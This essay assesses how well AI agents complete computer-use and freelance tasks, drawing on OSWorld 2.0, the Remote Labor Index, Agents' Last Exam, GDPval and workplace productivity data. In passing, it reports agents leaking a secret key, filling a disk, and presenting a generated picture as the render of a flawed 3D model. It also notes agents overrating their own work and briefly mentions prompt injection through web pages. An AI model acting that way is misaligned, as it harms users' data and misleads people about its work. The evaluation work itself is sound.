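Patel's second reason was the lack of data. Language models had been trained on a huge amount of text from the internet, but no comparable collection of recorded computer use existed. He doubted that models would soon build practice programs for themselves. Yang and colleagues did something similar when they had agents generate about 9,000 tasks. *Beyond Task Completion* (2026) describes a broader move from collected data towards automatically generated tasks and practice on many desktops at once.

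But practice tasks are only a partial substitute for records of real work. *OSWORLD 2.0* reports that when a language model proposed tasks, many had unrealistic files or strung together unrelated operations. Alibaba's team found that models that did well on simulated phones often failed on real ones, so it added more than 100 physical phones to the training. Practice also works best when software can check the result. Software can easily check whether a file contains the right total, but checking whether an expense claim was reasonable is much harder.

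His third reason was that even simple ideas take a long time to get working. By his count, two years passed between the launches of GPT-4 and o1, OpenAI's first model trained to reason at length, although the method looked simple in retrospect. Computer use has needed similarly slow engineering work, as the problem with long scripts shows. But many groups have worked on it at once, and Yang and colleagues list several that adjusted the same basic training method in different ways.

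Progress has been faster than this reason would suggest. OpenAI estimates from simulations of its own models that GPT-6 Astra takes about 40 minutes per task on an offline subset of OSWorld 2.0, compared with about 75 minutes for GPT-5.6 Sol. It also reports a higher partial score for GPT-6 Astra.

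## How reliably agents complete work on a computer

An agent that finishes a task in 40 minutes saves an employer little if somebody then spends an hour finding its mistakes. To measure how often agents get the work right, researchers give them tasks on a simulated desktop and check the files, records and messages they leave behind.

### Short tasks and the human baseline

The original OSWorld, from 2024, has 369 tasks, such as tidying a column of film titles in a spreadsheet. A typical task takes a person about two minutes. Each task is graded pass or fail, and people passed 72.36%. Developers now mostly report scores on a revised version, OSWorld-Verified, and compare them with the original human pass rate.

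Agents seem to have overtaken people on OSWorld between December 2025 and April 2026. AIgazine, an AI news site, reported that an agent combining GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 reached 72.6% in December. Wizwand's *Computer Use on OSWorld (Verified)*, a page that collects results, lists 66.3% for Claude Opus 4.5 alone, 72.5% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 75% for GPT-5.4. Both sources are second-hand, but Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues (2026) also wrote in April, in *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents*, that agents had passed the human baseline. Claude Sonnet 4.6 averaged 70.2% in their runs, so whether that model beats people depends on the run.

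Scores have since risen well past the baseline. *OSWORLD 2.0* reports 83.5% for Claude Opus 4.8 in June 2026, and *cua-speedrun* (Aggarwal, Jang and colleagues, 2026) cites developers' figures of up to 86.1% in September.

The short tasks no longer distinguish well between strong agents. Aggarwal and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University tested many models on the same equipment. Gemini 3.8 Flash on its lowest reasoning setting and GPT-6 Astra on its highest both scored 91.6% on 50 OSWorld tasks. On 52 tasks from OSWorld 2.0, Gemini scored 35.3% and Astra 76.9% with the same settings.

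### 108 longer workflows

OSWorld 2.0, a test released in June 2026, has 108 workflows. The median workflow takes a skilled person about 1.6 hours, about 48 times as long as the median task in the original test. The test includes self-hosted copies of 31 websites, such as an email service, a bank and a team chat. In some tasks, messages arrive while the agent is working. In others, information is missing and the agent can ask a simulated user, a language model that has only the information the task's designers gave it.

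When the agent stops, software runs about 27 checks on the computer's final state. A language model judges things like whether an email suits the situation, but these judgements make up only 11.5% of the total score. Two people completed every task before the researchers accepted it.

The tasks are more realistic than most, but about 90% came from trained annotators who learned the software from tutorials and documentation, rather than from people who do the work for a living. Interviews with practitioners led to good tasks but were too expensive to use widely.

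Claude Opus 4.8 did best in June, with a binary score of 20.6% and a partial score of 54.8%. GPT-5.5 had 13.0% and 49.5%.

### How an agent can do half the work and finish a fifth of it

The binary score is the share of tasks in which the agent passes every check. The partial score is the average share of checks it passes per task, including tasks it doesn't complete. Suppose an agent attempts five tasks with 20 equally important checks each:

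| Task | Checks passed | Share | Complete |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Expense claim | 20 | 100% | Yes |
| Visa application | 16 | 80% | No |
| Purchase orders | 10 | 50% | No |
| Slide deck | 7 | 35% | No |
| Video edit | 2 | 10% | No |

The agent's partial score is 275% ÷ 5 = 55%, but its binary score is 20% because it completed one task in five. These are close to Claude Opus 4.8's actual scores. A second agent that completed two tasks and passed a quarter of the checks on the other three would also have a partial score of 55%, but its binary score would be 40%.

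The partial score can overstate how useful the work is. An office may refuse a visa application with 16 correct entries out of 20, and the applicant doesn't know which four are wrong. The binary score can understate how useful the work is, because it counts an otherwise perfect slide deck as a failure if the file is saved under the wrong name.

Most of the agents' failures in June were tasks left unfinished. GPT-5.5 scored zero on only 19% of tasks. Claude Opus 4.8 used about six times as many output tokens, which raised its partial score about five points above GPT-5.5's and its binary score nearly eight points above. Its main advantage was finishing tasks that both models could partly do.

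### What differs between published scores

Developers have reported much higher scores since June, but under different conditions. Steel.dev, a site that tracks results for agents, records how each run was set up. The main differences are these:

- **Version.** The researchers released a new version in August 2026 with changes to the tasks and grading.
- **Choice of tasks.** OpenAI and Google report scores on an offline subset, which needs no internet access. Anthropic modified both the tasks and the grading when it tested Claude Fable 5.1.
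- **Step limit.** Claude Opus 4.7, taking one action at a time, completed 4.6% of tasks within 150 steps, 13% within 300 and 13.9% within 500.
- **Batching.** Claude Opus 4.8's binary score was 18.5% without it and 20.6% with it.
- **Number of runs.** Anthropic's score for Claude Opus 5 is an average of five runs, while Google's for Gemini 4 Argon is the best of three.

The table combines Steel.dev's list, as of late November 2026, with Snorkel AI's October leaderboard for *OSWORLD 2.0*. Snorkel AI helped develop the test.

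| System | Source and conditions | Binary | Partial |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | The test's authors, June | 20.6% | 54.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Snorkel AI | 27.3% | 62.7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Snorkel AI | 31.4% | 68.3% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Highest entry on the leaderboard | 44.3% | 77.7% |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | Meta, August version | 32.0% | 66.9% |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | Leaderboard | 39.3% | 69.6% |
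| Claude Fable 5.1 | Anthropic, modified tasks and grading | 41.7% | 77.9% |
| Sai | Simular, which makes it | 28.3% | 73.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI, offline subset | – | 72.6% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Google, offline subset | – | 69.2% |

Claude Opus 5 has two binary scores, 13 points apart. The leaderboard lists both runs as using maximum effort and batching, and gives no reason for the gap. The higher score, 44.33%, doesn't match a whole number of tasks out of 108, since 47 would give 43.52% and 48 would give 44.44%. The run may have left out some tasks, or the figure may be an average. Muse Spark 1.3 also has two scores, seven points apart, so a difference in set-up seems more likely than luck.

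Ranking systems by partial score can also mislead an employer who needs finished work. Sai's partial score is six points higher than the one Meta reports for Muse Spark 1.3, but its binary score is nearly four points lower.

The fairest comparison between OpenAI's and Anthropic's models is on the offline subset. OpenAI reports a partial score of 72.6% for GPT-6 Astra, slightly above the 70.2% it cites for Claude Opus 5 from a run by the test's creators. OpenAI's announcement gives no binary score, so it doesn't show how many of the workflows Astra finished.

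Despite these problems, agents have clearly improved since June. Even the lower of Claude Opus 5's two binary scores is about 1.5 times June's best score. But in every published run, agents left more than half of the workflows incomplete.

### Time and cost

Aggarwal and colleagues timed each agent from when it received its instruction until it stopped, and recorded what the model cost to run. The table shows some of their September 2026 results. All agent scores include partial credit.

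| System and reasoning setting | Test | Score | Time per task | Model cost per task |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-6 Astra, low | OSWorld | 90.8% | 90 seconds | $0.53 |
| Claude Opus 5, low | OSWorld | 87.6% | 86 seconds | $0.39 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, low | OSWorld | 91.6% | 127 seconds | $0.11 |
| Person | OSWorld | 72.4% | 112 seconds | – |
| GPT-6 Astra, highest | OSWorld 2.0 | 76.9% | 21 minutes | $8.18 |
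| Gemini 3.8 Flash, medium | OSWorld 2.0 | 59.9% | 34 minutes | $2.91 |
| Claude Opus 5, low | OSWorld 2.0 | 52.1% | 23 minutes | $10.01 |
| Person | OSWorld 2.0 | – | About 96 minutes | – |

Agents now take about as long as people on short tasks and much less time on long ones. The comparison is rough because the human times are medians for the full tests, whereas the agents' times are averages for smaller sets of tasks. OpenAI estimates that Astra takes 40 minutes per long task, which is about twice as long as Aggarwal and colleagues measured but still less than half the human time.

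An agent can take longer to finish a task when it does too little reasoning. On its low reasoning setting, an older model, Gemini 3 Flash Preview, kept trying to enter spreadsheet text with key combinations. It took 492 seconds per short task and scored 33.6%, compared with 268 seconds and 57.6% on the medium setting. Faster screenshots can also slow an agent down. They increased Astra's time from 90 to 99 seconds, because it sometimes received a picture of the screen before a window had opened and had to request another.

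The cost of long tasks has fallen a great deal. In June, the best agent, Claude Opus 4.8, cost about $72 per task and usually left the task incomplete. A person paid $30 an hour would cost less, at $48 for 1.6 hours.

At $8 per task, the cost of the model matters less than the cost of checking its work. Suppose a person earning $30 an hour checks every result for 15 minutes, which costs $7.50, and redoes each failed task from the beginning for $48. If the agent completes a share p of tasks, the average cost per task is

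8 + 7.50 + 48(1 − p)

This is below $48 only if p is more than 32%. If checking takes 40 minutes, the agent has to complete more than 58% of tasks. Both thresholds would be lower if a person could repair a failed task instead of redoing it. Under these assumptions, agents have improved enough since June to save some money instead of losing it, provided their work is quick to check.

### How agents lose track of a task

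*OSWORLD 2.0* analyzes the agents' failed attempts. The agents could generally click, type and write code well enough. Their failures more often came from losing track of what the task required.

Some agents forgot instructions, such as a required file format or a rule for naming files. Others lost details they had found early on. When Claude Opus 4.7 filled in the expense claim, it kept most of the evidence through a long series of screens, but the daily allowance and the attachments were wrong by the end.

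Agents also missed information that arrived during a task. In the purchasing task, a message in the team chat overrides an earlier rule while the agent is reading another request, and a later message changes the budget and the permitted suppliers. Agents tended to treat the chat as background and continue with their original plan.

When information was missing, agents often guessed instead of asking. In one task, agents had to apply for a student visa document, but some of the financial evidence was missing. Weaker agents submitted the incomplete application, although they could have asked the simulated user for the evidence.

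Finally, agents submitted the expense claim without checking that the fields and supporting documents were right. Sometimes an agent detected a problem but didn't change its plan.

An accounts clerk who made these mistakes would need constant supervision, however well they used the software. Clicking more precisely would not fix the mistakes, because avoiding them requires the agent to keep an accurate record of the task and revise it as things change. That depends more on memory and judgement than on skill at operating software.

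The evidence for two of these failures is thin, because only ten of the 108 tasks change while the agent is working and only six test whether it asks the user. Both situations are common in offices.

Agents did worse on longer tasks, as expected if errors compound. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 completed 20% to 24% of tasks that take a person less than 45 minutes. No model in the comparison completed more than 10% of tasks that take 137 to 163 minutes, or any that take longer. But even among tasks that take a person less than half an hour, 44% had an average partial score below 30%. Many of these low-scoring tasks require reacting quickly to a changing screen or looking at an edited picture or video to check that it is right.

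An agent can also complete a task but cause damage that the task's main score doesn't measure. One agent uploaded a software project to a shared site without noticing that the project contained a secret access key. Another filled a disk by downloading 372 megabytes of audio when about 398 megabytes were free.

All of this describes models from the first half of 2026. OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra asks focused questions when the answer could change the result, and takes in new requirements without dropping earlier ones. In Codex, Astra can also keep notes and search earlier parts of a session that no longer fit in the context window. These changes address the right problems, but OpenAI gives only examples of the better questions, with no score. The rise in total scores doesn't show which mistakes have become rarer.

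### Running the same task again

An average score doesn't show whether an agent fails the same tasks every time or fails at random. Failing the same tasks would be easier for an employer to manage.

Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues measured agents' reliability by running them repeatedly on the same OSWorld tasks. An agent based on GPT-5 passed about 78% of tasks at least once in ten attempts, but only about 36% all ten times. Claude Sonnet 4.6 passed 70.2% of tasks on average and 61.2% in all three attempts. When the researchers made cosmetic changes to the screen in two of the attempts, the share it passed in all three fell to 55.7%.

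Unclear instructions caused part of the inconsistency, because an agent could interpret the same request differently on each attempt. After the instructions were rewritten to state what the checks required, the share of tasks passed in all three attempts rose to 67.3% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, and from 45.4% to 57.6% for the GPT-5 agent. An agent that doesn't ask what a vague instruction means, as a person could, is less consistent as well as less accurate.

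Newer models are much more consistent on short tasks. Aggarwal and colleagues ran GPT-6 Astra five times on each of 50 OSWorld tasks. It passed 42 tasks every time, two tasks four times, and the other six never. Its average pass rate was 87.2%, so if its failures had been random, it would have passed only about half of the tasks all five times, rather than 84%. An employer could therefore learn from a short trial which tasks to give such an agent.

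Weaker models can get the same average score on two runs even when many individual results change. *ComponentBench* (2026) ran GPT-5 mini twice on 278 small tasks, and the model passed 52.5% both times. But 17.3% of the tasks had a different result the second time, which means that about 24 changed from pass to fail and about 24 from fail to pass.

These repeated runs used short tasks on a desktop that the researchers reset each time. Agents have many more chances to take a different path in long workflows, so consistency on short tasks may not carry over.

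### Real websites

OSWorld 2.0 uses copies of websites, so every agent gets the same pages. Real sites change their layout, block automated visitors and sometimes fail to load. *Are Online Skill and Memory Modules Always Worth Their Tokens?* (2026) cites a study in which simulated network failures greatly reduced web agents' success rates.

The available results from real websites mostly concern older models. *WebRetriever* (2026), which covers 1,550 tasks on 800 websites, used human judges to assess a set of web agents in July. The agents succeeded at basic navigation in 21.1% of cases on average, and in 29.2% when they had written instructions for the site. Gemini 2.5 Pro did best, at 45.2% with instructions. Agents that reach the right page also don't necessarily finish the task, which *WebFovea* (2026) describes as the central finding of *WebRetriever*.

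Success also varies widely between sites. *Emergence WebVoyager* (2026) tested Operator, an agent OpenAI launched in January 2025. Operator completed 68.6% of tasks overall, but 100% on apple.com and 35% on booking.com. Today's agents probably do much better. But an employer whose staff book travel all day would still need to test an agent on the booking site they use, because an agent with a good average could do very poorly there.

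Web pages can also carry hostile instructions that mislead an agent, and *Harness Matters* (2026) cites several studies of such attacks.

### The claim that computer use is solved

On 6 September 2026, the education consultant Leon Furze (2026) responded to the release of Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra by writing, in *Computer Using AI is Solved*, that computer use "has, for the most part, been solved". He did not consider this artificial general intelligence.

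Furze based his argument on his own work, in which he regularly uses a browser agent to manage parts of his website, update course materials and handle business administration. This is good evidence that agents are now useful to somebody who chooses the tasks and knows what the result should look like. It is weaker evidence of how well an agent would do a job unsupervised, because Furze can notice and correct mistakes on his own website.

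The tests support him on short tasks. The best agents score well above the human baseline at about human speed, for less than a dollar, and Astra's results hardly change from one run to the next. Some results on longer tasks support him too. Aggarwal and colleagues report that Astra scored 93.6% on MyPCBench, which tests work on a personal computer, and 94.2% on CUA-World, which tests long tasks. Both scores include partial credit and were graded by AI models. The researchers concluded that the field needs harder tests.

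OSWorld 2.0 is harder, and its results contradict the claim. An agent that completes 44% of workflows leaves more than half for somebody to find and finish. Much office work consists of workflows like the expense claim, not the two-minute tasks with clear instructions for which Furze's "for the most part" would be fair.

The main results of OSWorld 2.0 include no human score, so they may make agents look worse relative to employees than they are. People failed more than a quarter of the tasks in the original test, and many would probably miss at least one of 27 checks in a 1.6-hour workflow. The test also ends when the agent submits its work. In an office, the finance department would return a faulty claim with a comment, and the employee would correct it. If an agent can also correct its work, as it might, it would be more useful than its binary score suggests, as long as somebody else catches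 the mistake.

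## Whole projects under test

The median workflow in OSWorld 2.0 takes a skilled person about an hour and a half. Several tests now give agents larger, complete projects of the kind clients pay freelancers to do, such as an animated advertisement or a set of architectural drawings. The agent gets all the necessary files and instructions at the start, so it does not need months of experience at a particular company.

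### The Remote Labor Index

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) collects 240 projects that professionals, mostly freelancers on Upwork, had already completed. Each project consists of the brief, the input files and the professional's finished work. The median project took the professional 11.5 hours and cost $200. The averages are much higher, at 28.9 hours and $633, because a few projects were very large.

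The researchers left out work that involves talking to the client, such as tutoring, and work in a team, such as project management. They also left out work that evaluators could not easily inspect in a web browser, such as back-end programming. Brand and Burnham (2026) point out in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, a review for the research group Epoch AI, that these exclusions make the collection lean towards images, video and sound. That puts agents at a disadvantage, because they do some of their best work in code.

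Three human evaluators judge each project, and the majority decides. Each evaluator looks at the brief, the input files, the professional's work and the agent's work, and decides whether a reasonable client would accept the agent's version as the commissioned work. They rate the agent's work as worse than the professional's, as good, or better. The automation rate is the share of projects in which the agent's work is rated as good or better.

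Evaluators agreed with each other 94.4% of the time in the first round of tests. This is weaker evidence of reliability than it seems, because nearly all the agents' work was bad. Two evaluators who each accepted 2.5% of projects at random would agree 95% of the time.

### One project from brief to verdict

The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* shows how three models handled a bathroom renovation. The client supplied a scanned cadastral plan (an official drawing of the property), photographs of the site and measurements. The client wanted a clean floor plan with dimensions, options for arranging the furniture, and photorealistic pictures of the redesigned bathroom.

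Each agent worked on a virtual Linux desktop with more than 30 professional programs and had up to 24 hours. To do the job as an architect would, it had to read the walls and measurements off the scan, draw them to scale, build a 3D model of the bathroom and make the pictures from that model. A second agent, the critic, then opened the files, compared them with the brief and raised objections. The first agent revised its work until the critic had no more objections or the budget ran out.

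GPT-5.5 delivered an attractive picture of a bathroom, but it had made it with an image generator. Its actual 3D model was misshapen and had no surface textures. A client who used the picture to order fittings would have no reason to think they would fit.

Claude Fable 5 produced the most accurate floor plan and the most detailed model of the three, but the Center for AI Safety does not think a client would accept its work as finished.

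The verdict depends on how closely the evaluator looks. Mazeika and colleagues asked evaluators to spend no more than 20 minutes on a project, and the evaluators took 11.4 minutes on average. An evaluator who looked only at the pictures might well prefer GPT-5.5's bathroom, and would have to open the 3D file to discover the problem.

AI judges do badly at this. The Center built one that opens both versions of the work in real programs, and set its threshold so that it accepted about as much of four older models' work as people had. On newer models, the judge accepted 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, compared with 6.3% for people, and 18.8% of Claude Opus 4.8's, compared with 8.3% for people. It still ranked the models in nearly the right order. The Center thinks the judge was too generous because it could not operate the software well enough to inspect the work. An agent with that weakness will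 also struggle to find faults in its own work.

### From 2.5% to 15.8%

The table shows how the best results have risen. The rates are from the *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* leaderboard of Scale Labs, the test's other developer, as of 23 July 2026. The number of projects is calculated from the rate.

| System | Automation rate | Projects out of 240 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Manus 1.0 (the best in October 2025) | 2.5% | 6 |
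| Claude Opus 4.5 | 3.75% | 9 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 in Cowork | 4.17% | 10 |
| GPT-5.5 in Codex | 6.25% | 15 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.33% | 20 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% | About 38 |

Fable 5's score first appeared as 16.1%, for example in the early July newsletter *Import AI 464* (Clark, 2026). The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* explains that evaluators had judged only 218 of the 240 projects when the US government restricted access to the model. If Fable 5 had failed the other 22, its rate would have been 14.6%.

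Scale Labs gives no confidence intervals. Treating the 240 projects as a random sample gives Fable 5's rate a margin of error of about five percentage points, so its lead over Opus 4.8 is probably real, but the five-project gap between Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 could easily be due to chance.

Better models account for only part of the increase, because the test conditions also became much more generous. According to Brand and Burnham, the first agents had only an hour for each project and little of the relevant software. Their budget was $30 per project. In July the limit was 24 hours, and the budget was $50 for most models and $150 for Fable 5, whose tokens cost more. The critic was also new. More time and software alone may not have made much difference, since Claude Opus 4.5 had both and still completed less than 4% of projects. Running an older model in the July set-up would show how much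 the critic and the larger budget contributed.

The July results do not include Claude Opus 5, GPT-6 Astra or any later model, so today's best rate could be considerably higher.

### Short projects are not easier

In October 2025 the few successes were mostly in audio, image generation, writing and data retrieval. Agents separated a song's vocals from its accompaniment, made sound effects for a retro video game, designed logos and wrote code for interactive charts. Neither developer has published automation rates for each kind of project. With only 38 successes across 23 categories, most of those rates would be very imprecise.

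In the July results, agents' success was flat or rose slightly with the time a project had taken the professional. In OSWorld 2.0, by contrast, agents did worse on longer tasks.

The difference probably comes from the variety of work. The Center for AI Safety notes that a skilled professional can quickly transcribe music, which agents cannot do, while digital art may take a person hours and a model minutes. Human hours are a reasonable guide to difficulty among similar office tasks but a poor one across different kinds of work, so an employer can't assume that an agent will manage the shorter jobs first.

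### Agents' Last Exam

Human judges are slow and expensive, so Sun, Han and colleagues (2026) built Agents' Last Exam, a test that code can grade. It has 1,490 tasks in 55 fields, from option pricing to brain imaging. More than 250 experts helped develop it, many by submitting projects that had taken them days or weeks. The tasks are separate, unlike those in the *Continual Learning Exam*, which build on each other.

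The grading usually has two stages. For instructions that control a cutting machine, the grading code might first check whether the tool collides with anything, and give a score of zero if it does. Otherwise, the code measures how closely the finished surface matches the expert's version.

This method limits the test to tasks whose results can be compared with a reference. Sun and colleagues would accept recreating an existing game, because code can check the copy against the original, but would reject a task such as designing a role-playing game with monsters. High scores are therefore weak evidence that an agent can do the work when a client wants something new.

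Sun and colleagues divide the public tasks into three overlapping groups. The best system in their paper's October 2026 version was GPT-5.5 in Codex, which passed 24.0% of tasks overall:

| Group | Tasks | GPT-5.5 in Codex |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Near-Term, which current agents can partly do | 67 | 38.1% |
| Full-Spectrum, with at least one task from every field | 55 | 22.7% |
| Last-Exam, the hardest | 38 | 0% |

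On average, the systems passed less than 1% of the tasks in the hardest group. Clauday's *Agents' Last Exam*, a second-hand account of the original June results, gives 26.2% for the best system overall and an average of 2.6% for the hardest group. That average is hard to reconcile with the current paper, in which no system passed more than 2.6% of the hardest group, or one task in 38.

Agents have since improved on these tasks. Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam*, an archived leaderboard for the first version of the test, lists Claude Opus 5.5 at 38.2% in late November 2026. The model passed six tasks (15.8%) in what appears to be the hardest group.

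### Why 26% and 47% do not compare

A newer version of the test, 1.1, has higher scores. By 25 November 2026 GPT-6.2 Astra led it with 47.5%, followed by Claude Fable 5.2 with 46.9% and Qwen 4 with 46.7%. It would be wrong to conclude that agents had gone from 26% to 47% since June, because version 1.1 has a different set of tasks. Several models have scores on both versions, including those in Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam v1.1*, as of 23 November:

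| Model and harness | Version 1 (147 tasks) | Version 1.1 (122 tasks) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 5.5 in Claude Code | 38.2% | 43.4% |
| GPT-6 Astra in Codex | 34.2% | 42.6% |
| Kimi K3 in Kimi Code | 28.3% | 35.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex | 30.6% | 30.3% |

Three of the four models scored five to eight points higher on version 1.1, so some of the apparent progress comes from the change of tasks. On the first version's leaderboard, GPT-5.5 in Codex scored 26.6% and Opus 5.5 scored 38.2%, an increase of about 12 points. Mixing the versions gives an increase of 21.

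Scores on the same version can also differ. Claude Opus 4.8 in Claude Code passed 15.8% of the tasks in Sun and colleagues' paper but 27% on Snorkel AI's leaderboard. The order of the top entries on version 1.1 means little, since a single task is worth 0.8 points.

The cost of running these agents varies far more than their scores. Claude Fable 5 passed 25.7% of version 1 at an estimated cost of $4,340 for the whole set, while GPT-6 Luna passed 25% for $21. Snorkel AI warns that it may have tested a weaker variant of Fable 5, but that would not explain the difference in cost.

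### GDPval and APEX-Agents

OpenAI's GDPval has 1,320 tasks, mostly research and writing, from 44 occupations. In one, an account manager at a medical equipment maker has to prepare a quote for a client. Experts compare the model's work with a professional's and choose the better one or declare a tie. Windfall Trust's *Brief #1* reports that in the first results, experts preferred Claude Opus 4.1's work in 47% of cases. By February 2026, GPT-5.2 Pro had won 60% of comparisons and tied 14%.

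Artificial Analysis runs its own version, GDPval-AA, in which an AI model compares the work of different models. The results are given as Elo ratings, which measure how often one competitor beats another. *Claude Opus 5 is a workhorse* reports a rating of 1861 for Claude Opus 5 on the second version of GDPval-AA, over 100 points above Claude Fable 5. The comparisons include no work by people, so the ratings don't show how often Opus 5 would match a professional.

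*APEX-Agents* (2026), from the company Mercor, tests agents on the work of investment bankers, management consultants and corporate lawyers. The agent has to find what it needs among files that include duplicates and material from unrelated projects. An AI model then checks the agent's answer against a list of facts. Gemini 3 Flash had the highest score in January 2026, at 24.0%, and Claude Opus 4.6 reached 30% in February.

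| Test | Average human time | Who grades the work | Top score at the date given |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Remote Labor Index | 29 hours | People, by comparison with a professional's work | 15.8% (July 2026) |
| Agents' Last Exam 1.1 | Not given (hours to weeks) | Mostly code, against an expert's reference | 47.5% (November 2026) |
| GDPval | 7 hours | Experts, by comparison with a professional's work | 74% including ties (February 2026) |
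| APEX-Agents | 2 hours | An AI model with a list of facts | 30% (February 2026) |

In February the best score was 74% on GDPval and 4% on the Remote Labor Index, although people judged both by comparison with a professional's work. The most likely reason for the gap is that GDPval mostly requires documents and spreadsheets, while the Remote Labor Index requires animations and 3D models. Both kinds of task are "economically valuable work", so a single percentage for how much of that work agents can do would depend almost entirely on which tasks the test's designers chose.

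### What the failures reveal

Fable 5 failed 84% of the projects in the Remote Labor Index, and a lack of context built up on the job cannot be why. The professionals who had done the work supplied the briefs and files, so that these would contain enough information to complete it. Patel argues that agents cannot work as employees because they do not build up such context, but an agent that remembered its earlier jobs perfectly would have lacked the same skills as Fable 5 on these projects.

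These results need two qualifications. The freelancers had worked an average of 2,341 hours on Upwork, so they had presumably learned a great deal about their trade. But those skills would be useful to any client, and a developer could in principle train a model in them before release. A freelancer can also ask the client what a vague sentence means. The agent had to guess, which may explain some of its failures.

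Mazeika and colleagues sorted the faults that evaluators described in about 400 reviews. They found poor quality in 45.6% of the agents' work, missing parts in 35.7%, corrupt or unusable files in 17.6%, and inconsistencies between files in 14.8%. Some work had several faults. These figures describe the first agents, from 2025. They don't show what caused the faults, so linking the faults to particular missing abilities is partly a matter of interpretation. For example, an agent that delivered an eight-second video instead of an eight-minute one may have lacked a suitable tool, failed to watch the result, or ignored the brief.

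When an agent draws a digital floor plan that does not match the client's sketch, the likely cause is poor perception. Poor perception probably also explains why agents can't transcribe music or try out a game in real time. This is consistent with their weaknesses in tests of vision and sound.

If agents operate software poorly, that would explain many of the corrupt files. In the first tests, GPT-5 completed 1.7% of projects from a command line and 0.8% when it could use the screen, though the difference was only two projects. Agents' Last Exam provides better evidence. Graphical software is the main tool for 34% of its public tasks, but most agents seldom used it and wrote scripts instead.

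The harness partly explains this. Photoshop and Fusion 360 do not run on the Linux desktop that the Remote Labor Index uses, so agents had to use less capable programs. Brand and Burnham add that one early harness steered models towards a particular video generator, whose faults counted against the models. The harnesses in Agents' Last Exam were designed for the command line and had screen control added later, which may have encouraged agents to write scripts.

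Agents seem to have a more general weakness in checking their work. Mazeika and colleagues attribute many failures to agents' inability to verify their work and fix mistakes, especially in architecture, games and websites, where checking requires looking at the result or trying it out. The Center for AI Safety also found that agents were too optimistic about their work, and that adding a critic improved the results. This suggests that a model can find some faults when told to look for them, much as models in the perception tests read images better when told to describe them first.

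Other failures come from poor judgement about what a professional would deliver. Examples include childlike drawings made of basic shapes, and the picture of a bathroom that GPT-5.5 hadn't modelled. Fable 5's engagement ring design looked much better than earlier models' attempts, but the prongs holding the stone were crude and rounded.

Only Sun and colleagues break down failures by cause. They found that roughly three quarters of Claude Opus 4.7's failures in Claude Code came from misunderstanding the task or taking the wrong approach. They conclude that agents lack professional knowledge more than the ability to carry out a plan. For example, an agent that does not know how an engineer would use a simulation program will write its own script instead. The analysis covers one model in one harness, and newer models score much higher. But it agrees with *OSWORLD 2.0*, in which agents could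 mostly click and type well enough and failed for other reasons.

### What a high score would not show

Failure on self-contained projects can show that agents lack something other than experience in a particular company, but success is much weaker evidence that they are ready to replace people. In February 2026 Brand and Burnham argued that even very high scores on the Remote Labor Index, GDPval and APEX-Agents would not mean that AI could automate a profession end to end.

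Their main reason is that the agent gets one fixed set of instructions and hands in one set of results. In most jobs, people find out what is wanted over several conversations and revise their work after feedback. They also have to take account of the company's policies and plans, which none of the three tests includes. APEX-Agents is a little closer to a real office because the agent has to search among irrelevant files, but the instructions are still self-contained.

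To turn the accounts clerk's disputed invoice into a test project, somebody would have to collect the invoice, the order and the email about express delivery, write down which account such charges belong to, and state what the reply to the supplier should achieve. An agent might then handle the invoice correctly every time. But the test would leave out much of the clerk's job, which is to notice that the invoice is a problem, suspect that a colleague agreed to something by email, and remember the rule about the account. An employer who prepared a complete brief for every invoice would have to do that work.

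The objection is weaker for freelance work, which often arrives as a brief with files attached. An agent that matched professionals on nearly all of the Remote Labor Index could probably replace many freelancers on such projects. Mazeika and colleagues acknowledge that it might still do worse than people at work the index excludes, such as tutoring and project management.

Brand and Burnham expect agents that score high to change jobs without eliminating them, as coding agents have begun to do in programming. Workers would spend less time producing things and more time planning, delegating and checking what agents produce. How much time that saves depends on how long the checking takes. The evaluators spent 11 minutes per project, but that is probably a poor guide because they could compare the agent's work with a professional's finished version, which an employer would not have.

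## Missing ability or slow adoption: evidence from workplaces

A prepared test project cannot show why employers have handed so few posts to agents. Patel's explanation is that agents lack abilities that a job requires. Narayanan's history of the electric factory suggests another, which is that agents could already do far more if firms rearranged the work around them. The two explanations predict different things:

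| Situation | If agents lack abilities | If firms adopt slowly |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A firm reorganises around its agents | People still have to do much of the work | Agents take over much more of the work |
| Staff use the same agent for longer | Results improve little | Results keep improving |
| A much better agent comes out | Results improve quickly | Little changes at first |
| Some work gains less than the rest | It depends on skills or knowledge that agents lack | Its procedures have changed least |

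The best workplace evidence comes from programming, where firms have adopted agents most. It measures output rather than whether an agent could do an employee's whole job, so it tests these predictions only indirectly.

### A company that set out to double its output

In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company set its engineers the goal of doubling their productivity with AI within a year. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 of the company's developers from January 2024 to April 2026. The company measured productivity in pull requests, which are proposed changes to a program that a colleague normally reviews before they take effect.

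The average developer made 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many. AI probably caused only part of this increase. To estimate how much, the researchers measured how each developer's output changed after they started using AI tools, and compared this with the change in output over the same months among colleagues whose AI use had stayed the same. Their main estimate is that AI tools multiplied output by 1.46. The size of this effect is uncertain because developers chose when to start using the tools and how much to use them.

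The timing of the gains fits slow adoption. Developers' output rose by only about 12% when they started using AI, but it kept growing and, in one analysis, had doubled after nine months. The developers may have been learning which tasks to hand over and how to describe them.

But the tools were improving too. Three new Claude models came out during the study, and He and colleagues could not tell how much of the growth in output came from better models and how much from longer use. As a check, they tested an imaginary model release in August 2025, and it appeared to have as large an effect as the real ones.

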